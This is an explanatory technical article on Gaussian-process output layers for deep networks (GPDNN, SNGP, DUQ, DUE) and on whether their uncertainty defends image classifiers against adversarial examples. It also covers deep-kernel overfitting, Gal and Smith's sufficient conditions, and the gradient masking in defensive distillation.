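| Likelihood | Softmax | Robustmax |
| Averaging over latent values | Random sampling | One-dimensional quadrature |
| Input to each Gaussian process | A single feature | All the features |
| Inducing points | Fixed grid | Learned positions |

The grid speeds up matrix calculations, which allows many more inducing points, but it only works in a few dimensions. Even with two grid points per feature, a grid over 100 features would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, points. Wilson and colleagues therefore gave each Gaussian process one feature and combined the outputs with a learned mixing matrix. Bradshaw and colleagues let the inducing points lie anywhere in the full feature space, but computation time then grows faster with the number of points than it does with a grid.

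The difference affects the fallback. In the 2016 model, an input that is unusual in one feature returns only one of the Gaussian processes to its prior. Even if they all return to their priors, the mixing matrix can give some classes a larger variance than others, so the class probabilities may be unequal.

Most of the 2016 model's accuracy came from the network, and the Gaussian process added about a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the combined model raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.0% with a small convolutional network and from 90.1% to 91.0% with a 20-layer residual network. On the flight records, a Gaussian process on the raw inputs was about 67.5% accurate, a plain network 77.3% and the combination 78.1%.

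### Training a GPDNN and its accuracy on clean images

Bradshaw and colleagues used 100 inducing points for their MNIST models. They trained the small network for 6,000 steps of 250 images each, or about 27 passes through the training set. For CIFAR-10 they built two hybrids. They trained one from random starting weights, using a convolutional network with 50 final features and 100 inducing points.

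The other used a 40-layer DenseNet, a network in which later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. It had 25 final features and 80 inducing points. Bradshaw and colleagues could not train it from scratch, so they first trained the network with an ordinary softmax output for 225 or 300 passes through the data, then replaced that output with the Gaussian process and continued to 500 passes. They switched off dropout and batch normalisation, two standard training aids, for the second stage.

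The table gives the results on unaltered test images for the other networks. Log likelihoods are averages per image, and higher is better.

| Test set and network | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, GPDNN | Log likelihood, plain | Log likelihood, GPDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.0% | 99.3% | −0.039 | −0.038 |
| MNIST, deeper network | 99.6% | 99.4% | −0.021 | −0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, β = 0.001 | 76.9% | 77.7% | −1.235 | −1.612 |
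| CIFAR-10, β learned | 76.9% | 77.5% | −1.235 | −1.09 |

The differences in accuracy amount to 20 to 80 of the 10,000 test images, and they don't all favour the hybrid. With the DenseNet, the plain network's error rate was about 7%, and the hybrid's was usually slightly lower. But with only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, the plain network that trained longest had the lowest error. On MNIST, the hybrid's advantage was greatest with little training data, and adding a layer to the plain network closed only part of that gap.

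The new output layer therefore reduces accuracy little, if at all. The log likelihoods are less consistent. With β fixed at 0.001, the CIFAR-10 hybrid was more accurate than the plain network but had a worse log likelihood, because it assigned too much probability to its wrong predictions.

The feature extractor matters much more than the choice of output layer. Hensman and colleagues reached 98.04% on MNIST in 2015 with a robustmax Gaussian process on raw pixels and 500 inducing points. The small hybrid made about a third as many errors with a fifth as many inducing points.

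### Overfitting in deep kernels

The 2015 deep-kernel paper stated that the marginal likelihood calibrates the model's complexity automatically, without regularisation or cross-validation. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) tested this claim and found that deep kernels can overfit more than plain networks.

For regression, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

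−½ log|K + σ_n²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y

The term containing y measures the fit to the data, and the determinant penalises complexity. Ober and colleagues proved that if the model can learn its prior variance, the fit term equals −N/2 at the optimum for any kernel. Any difference in the objective between two fully trained kernels must then come from the determinant, which shrinks as the training points become more correlated. For two points with unit variance, correlation ρ and no noise, the determinant is 1 − ρ², so raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 improves the objective by about 2.

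A kernel with one length scale can barely exploit this, since making all points similar would spoil the fit. A network with thousands of weights can rearrange the features so that nearly all the points are highly correlated while the model still fits the training data. In a one-dimensional test with 200 points, Ober and colleagues obtained a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and the correlation between function values was close to 1 across the whole range of inputs. Such a kernel also undermines the fallback, which depends on correlations dropping to zero away from the data.

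Classifiers behave similarly, because the KL term in their training bound also contains the determinant of a kernel matrix. Ober and colleagues trained hybrids on CIFAR-10 with a modified 18-layer residual network, using the same type of inducing points as Bradshaw and colleagues. With batches of 100 images and no data augmentation, they obtained these results on the test set:

| Model | Accuracy | Log likelihood | Log likelihood on misclassified images |
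|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79% | −2.05 | −8.87 |
| Hybrid, trained from scratch | 63% | −1.37 | −3.38 |
| Hybrid on a fixed, pretrained network | 78% | −1.14 | −5.10 |
| Hybrid, pretrained and then trained jointly | 79% | −1.13 | −5.24 |

The result for training from scratch matches the difficulty Bradshaw and colleagues had with their DenseNet. With pretraining, the hybrid was as accurate as the plain network and had a much better log likelihood. It was still overconfident when wrong, since its log likelihood on the misclassified images was below the −2.3 that a uniform prediction would have scored.

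The benefit of joint training depended on the batch size. With batches of 500, the jointly trained hybrid's log likelihood fell to −1.45, while that of the hybrid with a fixed network improved to −1.07. Ober and colleagues concluded that the random noise from small batches, more than the marginal likelihood, protects deep kernels from overfitting. Bradshaw and colleagues used batches of 64 to 250, which may have helped their models. Wilson and colleagues used batches of 5,000 images in 2016, and their CIFAR-10 log likelihood improved only from −0.738 to −0.734.

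A more thorough remedy was to treat the network's weights as uncertain too. On the one-dimensional problem, Ober and colleagues sampled many sets of weights instead of optimising a single set, and the overfitting disappeared. An approximate version of this method gave the hybrid a log likelihood of −1.11 on CIFAR-10, compared with −1.89 for a plain network given the same treatment. Its accuracy was one point lower, and it needed more memory because it averaged over several sets of weights.

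Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the theoretical explanation. The best prior variance depends on the data and on the rest of the kernel, so after it is substituted into the objective, the term that looks like a pure complexity penalty also measures fit. They add that the original argument would apply equally to an ordinary RBF kernel, where an enormous length scale would shrink the determinant. In practice, training doesn't produce such a length scale because the fit would suffer.

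The algebraic point is correct, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. An RBF kernel has to trade fit against correlation, whereas a flexible network may be able to improve both on the training data. The reply also contains no new experiments that contradict the CIFAR-10 results. The two sides disagree less about practice. Wilson and colleagues accept that results are sensitive to the training method, and list options including pretraining with a frozen network, pretraining followed by joint training, and weight decay. They also recommend a conditional marginal likelihood, which can improve performance on small datasets. They maintain that deep kernels regularly work well without small batches.

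Other recent work constrains the model directly. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses a narrow prior on the length scales, so they can hardly change during training. The model loses little flexibility, because the network can get the same effect as a shorter length scale by spreading its features further apart. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead limits how much the network can stretch distances between inputs.

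## Feature distances and the spectral-normalised Gaussian process layer

Because the Gaussian process in a hybrid network measures distances between features, two images with the same features get the same prediction, however different they look. An adversarial perturbation can therefore change the output only by changing the features.

### How far the features move

With a single noise-free training point and an RBF kernel, the variance at distance d from that point in feature space, as a share of the prior variance, is

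σ²(d)/σ_f² = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

A shift of half a length scale raises the variance to only 22% of its prior value, while a shift of three length scales raises it to 99.99%. An attack that barely moves the features therefore adds little to the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

A large shift doesn't always produce uncertainty either, because the features may end up near training data from another class. Suppose a single latent function g decides between classes A and B, with positive values meaning A. There is one training image of each class, with g = 2 for A and g = −2 for B, and their features are four length scales apart. The prior variance is 1 and the robustmax has β = 0.001. An attacker starts from the image of class A and moves its features in a straight line towards those of class B:

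| Distance moved (length scales) | Mean | Variance | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.22 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −1.19 | 0.63 | 0.068 | 0.932 |
| 3.5 | −1.76 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 4 | −2.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If the attack moves the image's features only halfway to class B, the model's prediction is uncertain. At a shift of 3.5 length scales, the model predicts the wrong class with a confidence of 0.999. Its variance is the same as after a harmless shift of 0.5, because the attacked image's features are now close to those of class B's training examples.

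The uncertain region also shrinks when the classes lie closer together. With the two training points one length scale apart, the probability of B rises from 0.5 at the midpoint to 0.995 a tenth of a length scale further on.

The extractor determines how far a given perturbation can move the features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by the common budget of 0.031 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. With a length scale of 2, the full distance in the table is 8 units, which the features would cover if the extractor stretched this particular change by a factor of 4.7.

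### Feature collapse

An extractor can also shrink distances too much. Training rewards a classifier only for separating the classes, so the extractor may discard information that doesn't help with that. A digit network that recognised zeros only by their roundness might give a zero and a photograph of a wheel the same features. The Gaussian process would then classify the wheel as a zero with high confidence. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this problem feature collapse and concludes that the extractor needs a constraint.

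The usual constraint limits stretching and shrinking together. An extractor h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have features some distance apart. The upper limit is the useful one against adversarial examples. A perturbation of length 1.7 can move the features by at most 1.7L₂, and an attack fails if no other class's region lies within that distance. The lower limit guarantees only that the features move by at least 1.7L₁, which may be far too little to raise the variance.

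Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, obtained both limits for residual networks, whose blocks add a learned function to their input: x becomes x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α < 1, then the block as a whole multiplies distances by between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over several blocks, these factors multiply. For twelve blocks:

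| α | Lower limit L₁ | Upper limit L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

These are worst cases, and a trained network may behave much better. But the guarantee is only informative when α is small, and a network with a small α can do little more than copy its input. Preserving distances exactly would be undesirable anyway, since two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixels. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) therefore aims to preserve distances approximately, with a limit loose enough to keep the network accurate.

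### How SNGP works

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced in 2020, limits how much the network can stretch distances between inputs and uses an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. It uses a softmax instead of a robustmax and has no inducing points.

**Spectral normalisation.** The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates the norm of every hidden weight matrix. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound c, SNGP scales the matrix down so that its estimated norm equals c. For example, if c = 6 and the estimated norm is 12, SNGP halves every weight in the matrix.

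Liu and colleagues used a bound of 6 for their CIFAR-10 network because smaller bounds on convolutional layers reduced its accuracy. The proof requires α below 1. If each of twelve blocks contained a function that stretched distances sixfold, the upper limit on the network's overall stretching would be 7¹², or about 14 billion, and the formula would give no positive lower limit. The true factors are probably much smaller, since the method controls the norm of a convolution only roughly and other parts of the network rescale it. Even so, the distance guarantee doesn't cover this network, and the 2020 paper raises the possibility that some other mechanism preserves the distances.

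**Random Fourier features.** The output layer turns the features h into D new numbers, with D = 1,024 in the image experiments:

Φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

SNGP draws the entries of W from a normal distribution and those of b uniformly between 0 and 2π, and never trains them. For two feature vectors h and h′, the product 2cos(w·h + b)cos(w·h′ + b) averages to cos(w·(h − h′)) over b. Averaging this cosine over w gives exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. The inner product Φ(h)ᵀΦ(h′) therefore estimates the kernel, and dividing h and h′ by ℓ first gives a length scale of ℓ.

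The logit for class k is then Φ(h)ᵀβ_k, where β_k is a vector of D trainable weights. This turns the Gaussian process into a linear layer on fixed cosine features, and ordinary gradient descent can train that layer together with the rest of the network.

**Laplace covariance.** To get a variance, SNGP approximates the distribution of the weights β_k by a Gaussian centred on their trained values. In its basic form, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

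Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik(1 − p_ik)Φ_iΦ_iᵀ

where the sum runs over the training images and p_ik is the probability that the model gives class k for image i. The variance of the logit is Φ(h)ᵀΣ_kΦ(h). A single pass through the data at the end of training is enough to compute the matrix.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), images that the model classifies with near certainty add almost nothing to the sum, so they barely reduce the variance. If 5,000 training images shared one feature vector of length 1, the variance at that vector would be 1/(1 + 5,000·p(1 − p)). This is 0.0008 for p = 0.5, but 0.17 for p = 0.999 and 0.67 for p = 0.9999. A network that fits its training data too confidently would therefore show little difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

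**The mean-field rule.** The exact class probabilities would require averaging the softmax over the Gaussian logits. The 2020 version of SNGP averaged ten random samples. For the later experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced sampling with a formula:

p = softmax(z / √(1 + λσ²)), usually with λ = π/8

The divisor depends on the variance σ², so it acts as a temperature set separately for each input. Its effect on two classes whose logits differ by 5 is:

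| Variance σ² | Divisor | Probability of the leading class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.687 |

With a maximum variance of 1, the rule hardly changes the prediction, so any return to equal probabilities must come from the logits. The kernel's amplitude sets this maximum. Liu and colleagues chose the amplitude by minimising the log loss on held-out data like the training data, and the best values ranged from 0.001 for a DNA-sequence task to 20 for CIFAR-10.

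A more important limitation for the defence is that the rule divides the logits of all classes by the same positive number, so it never changes which class has the largest logit. If a perturbation makes a wrong class's logit the largest, the layer can lower its confidence but cannot correct the prediction. Lower confidence helps only if the system does not act on uncertain predictions.

### Whether the mean returns to zero

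The mean of an exact RBF Gaussian process returns to zero far from the data. SNGP approximates the kernel with finitely many random cosine features, which don't decay with distance, so its mean doesn't settle at zero, contrary to what Liu and colleagues claim. The estimated covariance with a distant point keeps fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D for D features, or 0.03 for D = 1,024.

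The size of the fluctuations in the mean far from the training data depends on how the training features are arranged. One training point with a value of 2 produces fluctuations of about 0.06. Ten tight, well-separated clusters with values of 2 or −2 produce about 0.2, and 256 separate points produce about 1. A good classifier usually gathers each class into a cluster, so the smaller figures are more realistic, and the probabilities would then come close to equality without converging to it. These figures are averages, and an attacker could find larger values by searching for an input where the fluctuations add together.

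The 2022 paper shows the effect in a one-dimensional regression. Away from the data, the exact Gaussian process returned to a mean of zero, and the random-feature version followed it but with periodic ripples. SNGP still improves on an ordinary output layer because its cosine features have bounded length. For fixed weights, its logits therefore can't grow without limit, unlike the logits of the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analysed.

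In the same regression, the mean of a Gaussian process with inducing points stayed negative outside the data. This appears to contradict the formulas for the GPDNN's output layer, which require the mean to reach zero far from every inducing point if the prior mean is zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the positions of the inducing points. If some of them lay beyond the data, the plotted range may have ended before the mean returned to the prior.

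### DUQ and DUE

Two related methods also measure distances between features but change the output layer or the constraint. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) stores one centre for each class and scores an input by applying an RBF to its distance from each centre. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), the method of the 2021 feature-collapse paper, is the most similar to the GPDNN because it also uses inducing points.

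| Method | Output layer | Constraint on the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| GPDNN | Gaussian process with inducing points | None |
| SNGP | Gaussian process with random features | Spectral normalisation |
| DUQ | RBF distance to one centre per class | Penalty on the size of the gradient |
| DUE | Gaussian process with inducing points | Spectral normalisation |

DUQ's penalty pushes the size of the gradient towards a target value from both sides. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for residual networks, because a block x + g(x) most easily satisfies the penalty by making g zero. In their CIFAR-10 test, DUQ was 94.7% accurate and SNGP 95.9%. DUE needs no pretraining, unlike the DenseNet hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* reports that DUE beat the other single-pass methods at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images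 from house numbers.

### Evidence on unfamiliar images

Researchers usually judge these methods by out-of-distribution detection. They train a classifier on one dataset, show it images from another, and check whether it is less certain about the second set. The standard score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

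Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately and averaged the results over ten training runs. CLINC is a set of requests to a chatbot, including some for services it doesn't offer, and the genomics task is to identify a bacterium's species from its DNA. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Plain network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP |
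|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CLINC | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Genomics, new species | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

The Gaussian-process layer helped on every task. Spectral normalisation also clearly helped on text and DNA, but it made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10, possibly because the loose bound of 6 constrained the image network very little. In a two-dimensional test with moon-shaped classes, only the network with spectral normalisation became uncertain everywhere away from the data. Without it, the hybrid was uncertain mostly along the boundary between the classes.

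Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained an 18-layer residual network on images of white blood cells, with and without SNGP, and tested both versions on six other image collections. SNGP's AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar images was between 0.97 and 1.00 on all six, while the plain network's ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. On familiar images, SNGP's accuracy was 98.1%, against 98.4% for the plain network.

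They also trained on brain tissue with amyloid plaques. SNGP scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on unrelated kinds of tissue, but only 0.448 on a second collection of plaque images. Its confidence was slightly higher on the new collection than on its own test images. Meleti and Nirschl attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets, which share a task and class labels. A distance-based method is likely to miss small differences, and an adversarial image differs from its original much less than one laboratory's slides differ from another's.

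Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, used SNGP to distinguish two types of lung cancer. SNGP raised accuracy per patient from 84.3% to 87.5%. Their complete system adds a filter for ambiguous regions and a statistical procedure for controlling errors. When half the slides came from other cancers, the system detected those slides and kept the same error rate as on lung slides alone.

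In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rank SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. They also repeat a warning that the reliability of these single-pass estimates varies with the architecture and training choices.

### Why detection scores don't measure resistance to attack

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Meleti and Nirschl included PGD or any other adversarial attack in their benchmarks. Both used unfamiliar images, and Liu and colleagues also used images with random corruptions such as noise and blur, but none of these images were chosen to exploit the model. An attacker searches for the rare perturbations that move the features into another class's region, so a high average score on images not chosen this way is weak evidence of how the model would perform under attack.

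The argument for equal probabilities also changes under attack. Liu and colleagues justify them as the safest prediction when the model knows nothing about the correct label. Under log loss, the worst case is that the correct class has the lowest probability, and equal probabilities make that minimum as high as possible. But an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the best output is "cat" and equal probabilities are second best.

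### Gal and Smith's sufficient conditions

The strongest theoretical case for using uncertainty as a defence is a theorem in Gal and Smith's *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018). They considered Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks, weighted by how well each explains the training data. They count an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it with high confidence, for instance above 0.9. This definition covers small perturbations that change a confident answer and meaningless images that the model classifies confidently.

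Their proof needs two main conditions. The model must classify all its training data correctly and with certainty, and ignore every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged. Its uncertainty must also rise quickly enough away from the data. The argument for two classes then runs as follows:

1. The model's output is continuous, so around each training image there is a ball within which the model still confidently gives the correct label.
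2. The model ignores label-preserving transformations, so every transformed version of a training image has such a ball too. With suitable training data, these versions cover all valid images.
3. Outside all the balls, the uncertainty condition keeps the confidence below the threshold.

Every possible input therefore gets either a confident correct answer or an unconfident one.

Gal and Smith illustrate the role of each condition with two concentric spheres, one per class. Earlier researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from such spheres and still found adversarial examples on them. A rotation-invariant network needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both perfectly, but it may be confidently wrong about points off the spheres. A Bayesian network without that invariance avoids confident errors but rejects almost every point outside its training set.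 A Bayesian network that is also rotation-invariant avoids confident errors and still classifies new points on the spheres.

The theorem guarantees less than its title suggests. It doesn't give the size of the balls, so a permitted perturbation may be large enough to move an image outside them. The model would then be uncertain about an image it should recognise, and an attacker could exploit this to disable the model. Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove that a model meeting the conditions exists, and that a Gaussian process may not meet them if its kernel lets uncertainty grow too slowly.

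To approximate the ideal, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling network weights. Their data were artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and their attack was an iterative gradient method with momentum. The table gives the share of images whose label changed:

| Largest change per pixel | Bayesian, attack | Bayesian, random noise | Plain, attack | Plain, random noise |
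|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack did only slightly better than random noise against the Bayesian network. At the larger budget, that network's predictive entropy on attacked images was 0.59, while the plain network's was 0.03, so the plain network was confidently wrong. But the attack drew only one new set of weights for each gradient, which made the gradients noisy. An attacker who averaged over many sets at every step would get a better direction. The Bayesian network was also much more sensitive to random noise than the plain network.

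### Which conditions a hybrid network breaks

Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label of a real photograph, let alone build invariance to them into a network. A tiny adversarial perturbation is one of these transformations, since the correct label stays the same. A network with all the right invariances would not change its prediction, so the success of attacks shows that ordinary networks lack some of them. Feature collapse is the opposite failure, in which the extractor is invariant to differences that do change the label.

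The uncertainty condition is just as hard to meet. A Gaussian process on raw pixels with a short length scale would nearly meet it, because its uncertainty rises quickly as an input moves away from the training data. But it would also reject most ordinary test images, which are rarely close to a training image pixel by pixel. A feature extractor solves that problem by bringing images of the same class together in feature space. The Gaussian process's uncertainty then depends on how unusual the features are, but the theorem requires uncertainty about unusual images, so an attacked image with features typical of another class violates the condition even if the Gaussian process works perfectly.

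Gal and Smith's ideal model averages over all its weights, and so over many feature extractors. A perturbation that fooled one extractor might fail on the others, and their disagreement would show up as uncertainty. The GPDNN and SNGP each have one fixed extractor after training and represent uncertainty only in the function applied to its features.

Averaging over the whole network helps only if the approximation is good. Gal and Smith also tested dropout, a substitute that takes less computation. It switches off random units and compares the resulting predictions. Dropout left "holes", regions far from the training data where the model was still confident. They found these without gradients, by searching a two-dimensional map of possible images for distant points with low uncertainty. The search produced only 15 meaningless images, 76% of which received a confidence above 0.9. Combining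 several dropout networks closed some holes, but with a budget of 0.175 the momentum attack still changed the label of 79% of MNIST images, compared with 91% for a single dropout network.

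## What the error rate, temperature and kernel settings change

A hybrid network's confidence depends on the robustmax's error rate β, the amount of white noise, and the kernel's variance and length scale. The softmax temperature has a similar role in an ordinary network. Each setting can affect the confidence, the predicted class and the gradient that an attacker follows. A setting that only weakens the gradient causes gradient masking.

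### The error rate β

The robustmax formula for the probability of class c can be rearranged as

P(y = c) = β/(K − 1) + (1 − Kβ/(K − 1))·p_c

where p_c is the probability that class c has the highest latent value. This is a straight line in p_c, and it slopes upwards for any β below (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 for ten classes. The class with the highest p_c therefore always has the highest final probability, and changing β in a finished model never changes which class wins.

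What β does change is the range of the probabilities. With ten classes:

| β | Lowest log likelihood | Highest log likelihood | Highest confidence | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −9.1 | −0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | −5.4 | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

Bradshaw and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 network made many more mistakes than their other models, so they also trained a version that learned β, which ended at about 0.04. This version made about as many mistakes, but the hybrid's average log likelihood rose from −1.612 to −1.09, above the plain network's −1.235.

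Much of this improvement comes from a smaller penalty for confident mistakes, which falls from 9.1 with β = 0.001 to 5.4 with β = 0.04. If all the hybrid's mistakes had been fully confident, this change would have raised the average by about 0.8, compared with the actual gain of 0.52.

The learned value is still too low for new images. The derivative of the training objective with respect to β is zero when β equals the average of 1 − p_c over the training images, where p_c is the probability that an image's correct class c has the highest latent value. A β of 0.04 therefore suggests that the correct class did not have the highest latent value about 4% of the time in training, compared with an error rate of 22.5% on test images.

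Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the error rate rose less and the log likelihood fell less for the hybrid with the learned β than for the fixed-β hybrid or the plain network. The higher floor explains some of the difference in log likelihood, but it cannot explain the difference in errors. For a given trained model, the loss falls as p_c rises whatever the value of β, so β changes the length of the gradient but not its sign, and FGSM uses only the sign. The difference in errors must come from the different weights and latent functions that the network learned alongside β, or from chance variation between two training runs.

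The Carlini–Wagner attack is more sensitive to β. Bradshaw and colleagues replaced the logits with the logit differences that would have produced the same probabilities under a softmax. For two classes, this difference is log(P₁/P₂). In the earlier two-class example with a gap of 3 and variances of 0.25, its derivative with respect to the gap is about 6.3 if β is zero, 0.07 if β is 0.001 and 0.002 if β is 0.04. Once the rival's p_c is far below β, further changes in p_c barely affect the log ratio because of the floor. An attacker can avoid this by using the difference between the latent means, which doesn't flatten.

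### Why a robustmax has no temperature

Because the robustmax depends only on ratios between the latent means and standard deviations, dividing every latent value by a temperature τ changes neither the probabilities nor the attacker's gradient. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the latent means and variances of 4, the leading class has probability p_c = 0.856. Dividing the latent values by 10 reduces the gap to 0.3 and the variances to 0.04, but leaves p_c unchanged. With a softmax on the means alone, the probability would drop from 0.953 to 0.574.

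In the additive-noise view of Liu, Ong and colleagues, a softmax implicitly adds fixed-size noise to each score, and dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as making that noise τ times larger. The robustmax has no such fixed noise, so dividing its scores by τ has no effect. Its nearest equivalent to temperature is the latent standard deviation, which a Gaussian process sets separately for each input.

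### Two uses of a softmax temperature

To calibrate a trained network with temperature scaling, the developer keeps the weights fixed and chooses the τ that gives the highest log likelihood on held-out images. With two classes and a logit gap of 5, raising τ from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.993 to 0.924. The predicted class doesn't change for any input, so the same adversarial examples still fool the network.

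A temperature τ used during training can change the weights the network learns. If it stays in place afterwards, it doesn't change what the network can represent, because multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by τ cancels it exactly. A single temperature learned together with the weights likewise affects only the course of training. But if the developer trains at a high temperature and then resets it to 1, the logits are far too large for the softmax.

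Suppose a plain network separates two classes by a logit gap of 5, and an attacker can reduce the gap by 200 per unit of change in the pixels. The same network trained at τ = 100 could learn logits 100 times as large:

| | Plain network | Trained at τ = 100, attacked at τ = 1 | Trained at τ = 100, attacked at τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Confidence | 0.993 | 1 | 0.993 |
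| Loss gradient per unit of pixel change | 1.34 | 10⁻²¹³, stored as 0 | 1.34 |
| Perturbation that changes the class | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient in the middle column rounds to exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial example at a distance of 0.025 still exists, within the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. The attacker can find it by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient.

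### Defensive distillation

A well-known defence had this weakness. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method has four steps:

1. Train a network with a softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the class probabilities it gives each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
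4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

They expected the probabilities to carry information about similarities between classes, which would make the second network smoother. In their tests, an attacker could change up to 112 pixels of an image to make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class. At a temperature of 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

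Papernot and colleagues also found that 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ on the distilled network, compared with 8 on the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. They showed mathematically that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient if the logits stay the same. But the logits grow during training, and the last step removes the temperature. According to the follow-up by Papernot and McDaniel, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), that step is meant to raise confidence.

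Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the total size of the logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at a temperature of 100. When they divided the logits by 100 and made two small changes to the original attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against the ordinary network, changing 45 pixels.

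In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits directly and succeeded on every image. The average L2 distance to a random target class was somewhat larger for distilled networks than for ordinary ones, 2.2 against 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Temperature doesn't seem to explain the difference, since its correlation with distance was −0.05 across MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. Adversarial examples from an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them by a wide enough margin.

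FGSM still did poorly against distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, so the scale of the logits was not the only reason that weak attacks failed. Carlini and Wagner could not explain this result. Stronger attacks, however, still found adversarial examples for every image.

### Attacks that do not depend on scale

For a softmax with logits z and correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

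∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i∇z_i

As p_y approaches 1, all the coefficients approach zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This left the network's decisions unchanged but markedly changed its measured accuracy under PGD. Their alternative attack replaces the logits with the cosines of the angles between the feature vector and each class's weight vector. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the softmax cannot saturate without further scaling.

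Croce and Hein built scale invariance into AutoAttack with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit)/(largest logit − third-largest logit)

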